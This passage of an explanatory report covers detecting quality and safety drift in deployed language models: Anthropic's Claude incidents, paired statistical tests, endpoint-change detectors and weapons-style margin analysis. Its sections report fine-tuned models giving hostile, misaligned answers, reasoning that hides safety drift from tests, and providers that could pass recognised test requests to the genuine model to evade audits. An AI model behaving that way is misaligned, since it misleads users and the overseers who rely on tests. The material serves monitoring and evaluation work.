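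Before a full release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers check some outputs by hand and tries the change on a small "canary" group. In this case, "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", the company said in a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can be right even if something went wrong on the way. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults had occurred.

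The faults overlapped, and each had its own symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't seem to share a cause. Even when complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Sampling could have revealed the misrouting if engineers had checked which type of server handled each request. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, a random sample of 287 Sonnet 4 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one misrouted request. Reading the answers alone might not have revealed the fault, since many were probably acceptable. Anthropic's remedies include more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluations on the systems that serve customers.

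In a comment quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn criticises the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. His criticism is fair for the compiler fault, because a direct test of whether the software ever drops the most likely token would be far more sensitive than grading whole answers. The weapons laboratories similarly test some components separately as well as the assembled weapon.

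### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, although the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. Customers who used the models directly weren't affected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. In this case, the internal tests had detected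 the decline, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

The March 26 change was meant to save money and time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a programming error, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model could still act but had no record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

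This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the error in most sessions, even when staff tried versions built for outside users. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released the fix on April 10.

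The company later asked its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it was given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Better review tools may catch some of these faults before release, though one case is weak evidence of how many.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in performance. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the line on April 20.

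Again, users complained before the company found the problems. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but it had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary complaints, and at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use and tests. Each change affected different users from a different date, so together the changes looked like a vague, general decline. The company credits users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

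Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public and to test every change in the standing instructions on each model separately. It also plans longer trials and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. Using the public version matters most here, because testing a different version means sampling from a population that customers don't use.

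### Further training can weaken safety

Fine-tuning adapts a released model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's records or a company's code. The new weights may make the model better at the intended job but cause it to behave worse elsewhere.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that training on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training. A customer can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without training it on any harmful examples or intending harm.

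Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, measured how much this varies. They took four small models and fine-tuned them on up to five kinds of harmless data, which gave 16 combinations. Before and after, they measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 cases the refusal rate fell:

| Training data | Change in refusal rate, in percentage points |
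|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0 to −5.6 |
| Computer code | −0.3 to −64.5 |
| General instructions | −26.4 to −44.2 |
| Medicine (two models) | −15.7 and −23.8 |
| Law (two models) | −28.4 and −35.9 |

After training on code, Llama 3.2 3B refused 13.6 percent of harmful requests, down from 78.1 percent, while Qwen3 4B barely changed after training on the same kind of data. Nobody could have predicted either result just from knowing that the training data was code. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure every version they deploy.

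The results also depend on the benchmark. After medical training, one model refused 79.5 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark but 22.1 percent in another. All these figures come from single runs on small models, by a team presenting its own software for repairing such drift. They are good evidence that large drops happen, but they don't show how common such drops are in the products people use.

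Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. On prompts designed to draw out unlawful discrimination, refusals fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, which would mean refusals fell from two to zero. The rise in answers citing these characteristics is the stronger finding, but the original model already did badly on these prompts, so fine-tuning made an existing defect worse.

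### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can give a model new harmful behavior as well as weaken its refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect was small when the training data presented the same code as teaching material, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

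The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that about 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the original team had picked to show interesting behaviour, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The gap again reflects the difference between targeted and representative sampling, and only the lower figure resembles a defect fraction for a defined set of questions.

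Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code to isolate the effect of the insecurity. Each trained model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the results. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Of the 12, they were the only ordinary chat models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Three other models showed the effect in one of the two runs.

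The misalignment also came late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before it appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, the developer could have avoided it by stopping training early and still kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Stopping in time requires testing the model for misalignment during training.

Other training data have stronger effects than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on models deliberately misaligned using medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts outside its training subject eight times, and 27 to 35 percent of the answers were misaligned. According to Kaplan, insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but a different team misaligned one of them by training it on bad medical advice. A model that resists one kind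 of data may therefore still be misaligned by another.

Researchers don't agree on why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three explanations: training strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model, the model picks up the intent the data imply, or the effect comes from the training process. The paper treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate failures. An operator should test for both, because a model can refuse every dangerous request and still volunteer bad advice.

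Kaplan's experiment shows how drift can stay hidden. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until three quarters of its training advice was harmful, and the change was clear only at 90 percent. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behavior as the harmful share grew. Measurements of the model's internal state also showed this steady change, even where its behavior with reasoning on looked normal.

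Even a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. A company could fine-tune a model, test it with reasoning on and find nothing wrong. If it later shortened or disabled reasoning to save money, the fault would appear without any further change to the weights. Companies do adjust such settings in finished products, as Anthropic did on March 4, though nothing suggests that its change exposed a safety problem. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The experiment used two small models and deliberately harmful data, so it doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning leaves such a hidden fault.

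### A variant is a new population

If engineers replace the batteries in half the weapons of one type, they can't use past tests of the old battery to assess the new one. They can still use their results for parts that the new battery doesn't affect, which may include a sensor in another compartment.

Fine-tuning is a more sweeping modification because no part of the model's behavior can be treated like an untouched compartment. Training on code, for example, can change how a model responds to a request for help with a crime. The operator therefore can't assume that any old test results still apply, and must restart the count of clean tests at zero.

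The first tests can be small. For the Llama model whose refusal rate fell from 78.1 to 13.6 percent, the developer could draw ten harmful requests at random from the same benchmarks and reject the variant if it refused fewer than five. A variant that still behaved like the original would fail this test about 1 percent of the time, and the damaged one would pass about 0.6 percent of the time. Detecting rare misbehaviour takes a much larger sample. Kaplan cites a study of nine open models in which insecure code raised the misalignment rate from 0.07 to just 0.68 percent. Even at the higher rate, a tester needs 338 answers for a 90 percent chance of seeing one misaligned answer.

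Nobody can do this for every variant of an open-weight model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined public variants of small models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The variants were selected for good documentation and variety, and they include some whose refusals were removed on purpose. Such a sample is useful for studying how safety fails, but it can't be used to estimate what share of public variants are unsafe. That would take a random sample, ideally weighted by how much people use each variant.

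### Testing after changes as well as by the calendar

Physical ageing can seldom be traced to a particular date, because gaps grow in a circuit and ingredients break down a little every day. Even a sudden failure isn't caused by anything someone did that day. Weapons engineers therefore have good reason to test at regular intervals. Most changes to an AI system, however, begin with someone's decision and are recorded in a log.

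Anthropic's six faults show what a calendar alone would miss. The last column gives the chance that a single test day every 90 days would have fallen within each period:

| Fault | Period until the main fix | Length | Chance of a test day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 30 days | 33% |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | 8 days | 9% |
| Compiler fault (Haiku 3.5) | Late August to September 4, 2025 | about 10 days | 11% |
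| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 days | 38% |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 days | 17% |
| Length limits | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | 4 days | 4% |

A test after every change would have come at the right time in all six cases. It would also have had to be sensitive enough to detect the defect. Anthropic tested for weeks before introducing the length limits, but those tests were not sensitive enough. The operator also has to count anything that can alter an answer as a change, including a load-balancing adjustment that the people responsible don't consider a change to the model.

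Some outside events also have known dates. The operator of a legal assistant can look up when an amendment takes effect and test the assistant that day. A hospital can do the same with a new clinical guideline.

Regular tests are still needed to catch changes that leave no entry in the operator's log. Users may begin to ask harder questions or find a new way around a filter without leaving a record there. A latent fault can also surface long after the change that created it, when an unrelated adjustment removes whatever was hiding it. A business that rents its model from a provider may not see the log at all, and Kaplan notes that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

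## How can a real change in a model be told from noise?

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. A business that can't see its provider's change log could look for changes by sending the same question every day, but it first needs to know how much the answers normally vary.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token partly by chance. It converts the model's score z for each possible token into a probability:

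P(token i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ (over all tokens j) of e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which the operator or the customer sets. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88 percent chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always chooses the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

In practice, greedy decoding doesn't give the same answer every time, though it should. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries to several providers of two open-weight models and ran the same queries on their own machines. Even with greedy decoding, the providers' outputs never exactly matched the ones from the researchers' machines.

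The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the result, and a language model adds up billions of numbers for each token.

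Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of addition varies mainly because of batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other customers are using the server. Many engineers assume the cause is that a chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but this is usually not the reason, since a graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The differences between batches are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In a test with a large Qwen model, 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. With software that adds in the same order whatever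 the batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

Hardware adds further variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy and answer length varied, more so for models that reason at length before answering. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones nearly removed the variation but takes more memory and time. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a less demanding remedy that adds less than 4 percent to the waiting time. It narrows the gap between number formats but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

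### The operator's test

An operator has both the old version and the new one, so it can put the same questions to each. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend a version of a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. Among the rest, let b be the losses, which only the old version got right, and c the gains, which only the new version got right. If the two versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the chance of at least b losses among n = b + c disagreements is:

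p = Σ (from i = b to n) of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × (1/2)^n

Suppose the bank puts 1,000 questions to two versions of its assistant, and they disagree on 100:

| Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy | Chance of so many losses if the versions are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | none | 54% |
| 55 | 45 | −1 point | 18% |
| 60 | 40 | −2 points | 2.8% |
| 65 | 35 | −3 points | 0.2% |

At the usual 5 percent threshold, the bank would conclude that the new version is worse once it saw 59 losses.

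A more common method is to calculate a margin of error for each version's score and combine the two as if they came from separate sets of questions. This makes the noise look larger than it is. Both versions find mostly the same questions hard, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores, and the effect largely cancels out in the difference. If both versions have accuracy γ and disagree on a share f of N questions, the variance of the difference is:

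- 2γ(1 − γ)/N if the scores were independent
- f/N for paired scores

With an accuracy of 50 percent and disagreement on 10 percent of questions, the assumed variance is five times the actual variance, so the assumed margin of error is √5, or about 2.2, times too wide. In the bank's example, the chance of a drop of two points or more would appear to be about 19 percent instead of 2.8 percent, and the bank would probably dismiss a real loss as noise.

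Weapons engineers can't use this method when a test destroys the unit, because they can't test the same warhead before and after a modification.

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on several open-weight models, using a collection of about 25,000 benchmark questions. Most of the changes were forms of quantization, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer digits. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

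| What changed | Questions on which the versions disagreed | Change in accuracy, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 | 63% |
| A different type of chip | 2.7% | +0.14 | 92% |
| 8-bit version of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 | 60% |
| 8-bit storage of the text processed so far | 9.0% | −0.79 | under 0.01% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | under 0.01% |

The first row is a control, in which the operator runs the old version against itself to learn how many disagreements to expect from noise alone. The third and fourth rows show why the number of disagreements is a poor warning sign. Both have nearly the same number, but in the third, losses and gains balance at roughly 1,100 each, while the fourth has about 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains.

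The smallest drop that the paper counts as detected is 0.3 percentage points, in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, with a p-value of 2.5 percent. That result is less secure than the others because the paper makes 17 such comparisons, so one p-value of this size would be unsurprising even if no version had got worse. With the roughly 20,000 questions used for that model, the test would also miss a true drop of 0.3 points about one time in three. The evidence is much stronger for a drop of 0.61 points in another version of the same model, which has a p-value of about 1 in 75,000.

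The number of questions needed to detect a given drop varies, because more disagreement between the two versions means more noise. If the bank's two versions had disagreed on 400 questions, with 210 losses and 190 gains, the drop would still be two points, but p would be about 17 percent.

Since only disagreements count, an operator can save time by leaving out questions unlikely to produce any. Kübler and colleagues ran the 12,032 questions of one benchmark ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 that the model always got right or always got wrong. Leaving these out kept 86 to 89 percent of the disagreements in two later comparisons. The shorter test suits routine checks of small changes. It is riskier after a major change, because an entirely new fault would stand out most on questions the old version always answered correctly, which the shorter test omits.

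A fault may also affect only one kind of task. Pooling all the questions works best when the loss is widespread, but it can hide a sharp drop in a small group. The paper therefore adds a test of the worst-affected group and another that combines the groups' separate p-values. It raises an alarm if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5 percent, which could in principle triple the false alarm rate.

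### What an outsider can detect

Customers who rent a model have no old version to run. They have only an endpoint, the address where they send requests for a particular model from a particular provider. They may not know whether the provider has quantized the model, trained it further or replaced it with a cheaper one. Researchers have developed several tests for this situation, and they differ mainly in what the tester needs.

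*Model equality testing.* Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a batch of answers from the endpoint with a batch from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and uses this count as their similarity:

distance = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

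If both batches come from the same model, answers are as similar between batches as within them, and the distance is near zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the batches many times and recalculates the distance each time. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It also detected light fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a different model would have.

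In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint, once each, and run each prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how highly their copy ranks its tokens, then find where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere from first to last, so an uneven spread over the 100 prompts is evidence of a difference. The tester needs the model's weights, which rules out closed models. The test rarely detected 8-bit quantization, but it was less prone to false alarms from formatting than model equality testing. One provider's answers lacked a space at the start, which shifted every character by one position and made the equality test report a difference every time.

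If the provider also shares the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, the tester can check tokens almost one by one. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a shared seed leaves far fewer outputs that an honest provider could have produced.

*Log-probability tracking.* Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this a number of times. They average each token's log-probability and compare the averages from two periods:

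S = (1/k) × Σ (over k tokens) of |average in period 1 − average in period 2|

Shuffling again shows how large S can get by chance. Probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token does, so the test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

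*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that detects model changes without log-probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At a temperature of zero, rounding errors decide such ties, so the answer varies from one try to the next. Almost any change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. To find border inputs, B3IT tries short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. On most endpoints it needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find a border input.

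In B3IT, the tester records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, prompts on which the model's top answers are nearly tied, and later asks for three more answers to each. If the model hasn't changed and two answers to a prompt are equally likely, the three new answers will be identical a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. On a benchmark of small changes, B3IT did nearly as well as log-probability tracking, and hourly checks cost about $2 a year. About a fifth of the 131 endpoints tested yielded no border inputs, so the method can't be used on them.

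*A test for resellers.* Many customers reach models through resellers, who could charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. Five prompts ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the tester compares how often each option comes up at the reseller and at the model's official endpoint. With 50 answers per prompt, the test made the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of the four models examined in detail, at a cost of 5 cents or less.

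The requirements compare as follows:

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | about 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights, on its own machine | 100 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities, now and from an earlier date | 10 to 24, one token each |
| Border inputs | A temperature setting near zero and earlier answers | 15, one token each, after the search |
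| Reseller test | Access to a trusted endpoint | 250, plus 5,000 once for reference |

### 189 endpoints over four months

Because log-probability tracking is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could query 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is so strict that ordinary noise is unlikely to explain the changes they found, but it could have missed small ones.

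They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in this table is one endpoint watched for a year:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
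| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The published weights of these models don't change, but each provider chooses its own number format, software and chips. Open-weight models probably also made up most of the sample, because OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which sell mainly closed models, had only 37 of the endpoints. Even so, the other seven providers had changes at about four times the rate of those three, with 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years compared with three in 11.3.

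No provider confirmed any of the 37. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 also appeared on a second endpoint for the same model, so there were slightly fewer separate events. At least one seems harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

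The border-input study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint-year. One was confirmed by an entry in the public change log of the provider Together AI. On January 29, 2026, Together AI had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Two other changes, at different providers, may have been a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

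### Different or worse?

All five outside tests detect changes in a model's outputs, but none of them measures whether the answers have got worse. They will detect a change when a provider repairs a fault, and may detect one when it installs new chips. In Kübler and colleagues' experiment, the 8-bit version of Llama changed thousands of answers without lowering accuracy, and a sensitive test would probably have detected the difference.

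A change in settings can look like a different model, so a failed test does not prove that a reseller has cheated. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but varied the standing instructions, the temperature and the format of the answer. After minor changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed up to 31 percent of tests, and some other models failed more often. GPT-6 Sol failed every test after large changes.

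A customer can use a cheap test to detect changes. When it detects one, the customer sends its own stored questions to the endpoint, grades the answers, and compares the grades with those from before the change, using the same paired test an operator would use. The customer has to collect the earlier answers in advance, because it can't go back to the old version.

A negative result also doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. Tests that look only at the first token would miss a change that just shortens long answers. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's misrouting affected 0.8 percent of requests, about two of 250 test requests would have gone to the wrong servers, far too few to change the overall pattern.

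### Providers that recognise a test

A provider can exploit this weakness to hide a change. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. If a share q of the answers comes from the cheaper model, the distance in model equality testing shrinks to q² of its full value, or one twenty-fifth when q is 20 percent. In their experiment, the test detected a 20 percent substitution about 5 percent of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

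Mixing is easier to detect if the tester has reference answers from the likely substitutes. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated the share of substituted answers with a typical error of about six percentage points from 250 requests, even when half the answers came from the other model. The simulations assumed that the reseller treats test requests like any others.

A provider could evade some tests by recognising well-known benchmark questions, or a customer that sends the letter "x" every hour, and passing those requests to the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because inconsistencies could come to light elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their argument is plausible for a large company but less so for an anonymous reseller. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test is harder to spot because it sends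 ordinary prompts once each, but they have not tried it against a provider that knows the method.

Providers can also make testing harder without singling out testers. They can stop returning log-probabilities or refuse requests for very short answers. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, but not for direct requests. The single-token test no longer worked for the OpenRouter requests, though nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change to prevent monitoring.

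A customer's best defence is to draw its test questions at random from its own past requests and mix them with live ones. The provider then can't treat the tests better than ordinary traffic. These answers are longer than single tokens and cost more to compare, so the customer can't test as often.

If the provider cooperates, hardware can verify which model is running. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the server's output by less than 3 percent and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16 percent. Customers would have to trust the chip maker, and the provider would have to publish enough about its software and weights for customers to check the record.

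## Can measuring margins give warning before failures appear?

Pass/fail tests reveal a problem only after units have begun to fail. A battery that must supply 24 volts passes whether it supplies 27 volts or 24.1. If engineers also record the voltage, they may notice the margin shrinking while every battery still works.

### Why 15 measurements can replace 230 tests

Suppose engineers measure 15 batteries and find an average of 26 volts with a standard deviation of half a volt. Sandia's k-factor expresses the margin in standard deviations:

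k = (mean − failure threshold) / standard deviation

Here k is (26 − 24) / 0.5, or 4. If the voltages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the curve's position and width determine what fraction of batteries falls below 24 volts. Each good battery's voltage therefore helps to locate the curve, whereas in a pass/fail test the battery counts only as one more success.

Fifteen batteries give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so a small sample needs a larger k than a large one to support the same claim. Raboin reproduces these values, all for 90 percent confidence, from a 1963 monograph by D. B. Owen. The last column shows how many pass/fail tests, with no failures, would support the same reliability.

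| Reliability | k needed with 5 measurements | With 15 | With 30 | With 200 | With unlimited data | Pass/fail tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.400 | 2.329 | 2.080 | 1.793 | 1.645 | 45 |
| 99% | 4.666 | 3.212 | 2.884 | 2.514 | 2.326 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 6.111 | 4.215 | 3.794 | 3.326 | 3.090 | 2,302 |

With a k of 4, the 15 batteries support a reliability of 99 percent. Fifteen clean pass/fail tests would support only 86 percent.

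Raboin's worked example doesn't match this table. It sets a requirement of 99.9 percent but uses 2.326, the limit for 99 percent, and concludes that a product qualifies if 15 tests give a k above 3.212, whereas the table requires 4.215. The designers in the example aim for a k of 3.5, which seems to leave a margin of 1.17. The correct limit is 3.090, so the margin is only 0.41, and they would need about 75 measurements with an observed k of 3.5 to support 99.9 percent. Raboin pairs the figures correctly a few lines later, apart from a misprint.

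Measuring saves the most work when the margin is large. In an example from *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, 50 pass/fail tests give about 60 percent confidence that under 2 percent of a stock of 500 is defective. Five measurements can give 90 percent confidence in the same claim if the average unit is at least six standard deviations above the threshold. A product whose true margin only just meets the requirement has a 10 percent chance of passing such a test, however many units the engineers measure.

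The saving also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, a true k of 3.09 means that 0.1 percent of units fall below the threshold. Without any assumption about the shape, the same k guarantees only that no more than 9.5 percent do. A few dozen measurements give a lot of information about the middle of a distribution but very little about its far end, where the failures are.

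### Margin divided by uncertainty

The k-factor treats the failure threshold as a known number. Often it is uncertain too, because one part breaks at a slightly lower load than another. The weapons laboratories therefore use a ratio that includes both uncertainties, in a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties:

confidence factor = (mean performance − mean threshold) / √(σ_P² + σ_T²)

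σ_P and σ_T are the standard deviations of the performance and the threshold. In Raboin's example, performance averages 8, the threshold averages 3, and both standard deviations are 1, so the ratio is 5/1.41, or 3.54. Raboin treats ratios above 3 as high confidence and says that anything below 2 needs closer study.

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the third weapons laboratory, report such ratios every year for the nuclear explosive package, which they can no longer explode in tests. They calculate each ratio for the worst conditions the weapon must withstand, typically "old and cold", and allow for errors in their simulations. In the example, raising one standard deviation by 10 percent and the other by 20 percent lowers the ratio to 3.07.

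The ratio also depends on what the engineer chooses to measure. Raboin describes a loaded beam whose failure can be calculated from either the bending moment or the stress in the material. The same data give a ratio of about 2.5 for the moment and 3.5 for the stress. If these ratios were treated as standard deviations on a normal curve, the beam would be about 30 times as likely to fail in the moment calculation as in the stress calculation. The ratio is therefore better for comparing a weapon with its own past than for estimating its probability of failure.

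### What a good margin leaves out

In a hypothetical stock of 500 batteries, ten have a broken connection and supply nothing, and the other 490 average 27 volts with a standard deviation of half a volt. An engineer who measures 15 at random has about a 73 percent chance of drawing only good ones. In that case, k will be around 6, which according to the table supports a reliability above 99.9 percent, although the true figure is 98 percent.

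This is Bierbaum and Robertson's main objection to relying on measured data. In their experience, some complex devices have far more separate flaws of this kind than cases of thin margin, because designers take care to leave plenty of margin. Raboin favours margin analysis but concedes that the most serious unknown is a failure mode nobody has thought of, since every ratio describes one known way to fail.

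Measuring the wrong quantity can also mislead. With stress voiding, for example, the current stays normal until the growing voids break the circuit. To catch the decay, an engineer must think to measure the voids, be able to do so, and measure consistently enough not to mistake the effect of a new instrument for a change in the part. Measurements on a complete device reflect more kinds of failure, but they may not show a change in one component until late.

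Livermore sometimes combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying them:

reliability = reliability implied by the margin × (1 − dud rate)

The dud rate comes from pass/fail tests. At a confidence factor of 4, the margin implies a reliability of 99.997 percent. If 230 tests without a failure put an upper limit of 1 percent on the dud rate, multiplying the two reliabilities still gives about 99 percent, so almost all the remaining doubt concerns duds. Bierbaum and Robertson recommend using the larger of the two sample sizes that margin testing and pass/fail testing require, and warn against cutting the number of tests because the margins look good.

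### What could serve as a margin in AI?

A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may still have come close to answering it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The probability of a harmful answer to a given question is therefore a natural candidate for a margin, and it can rise long before testing each question once would reveal a problem.

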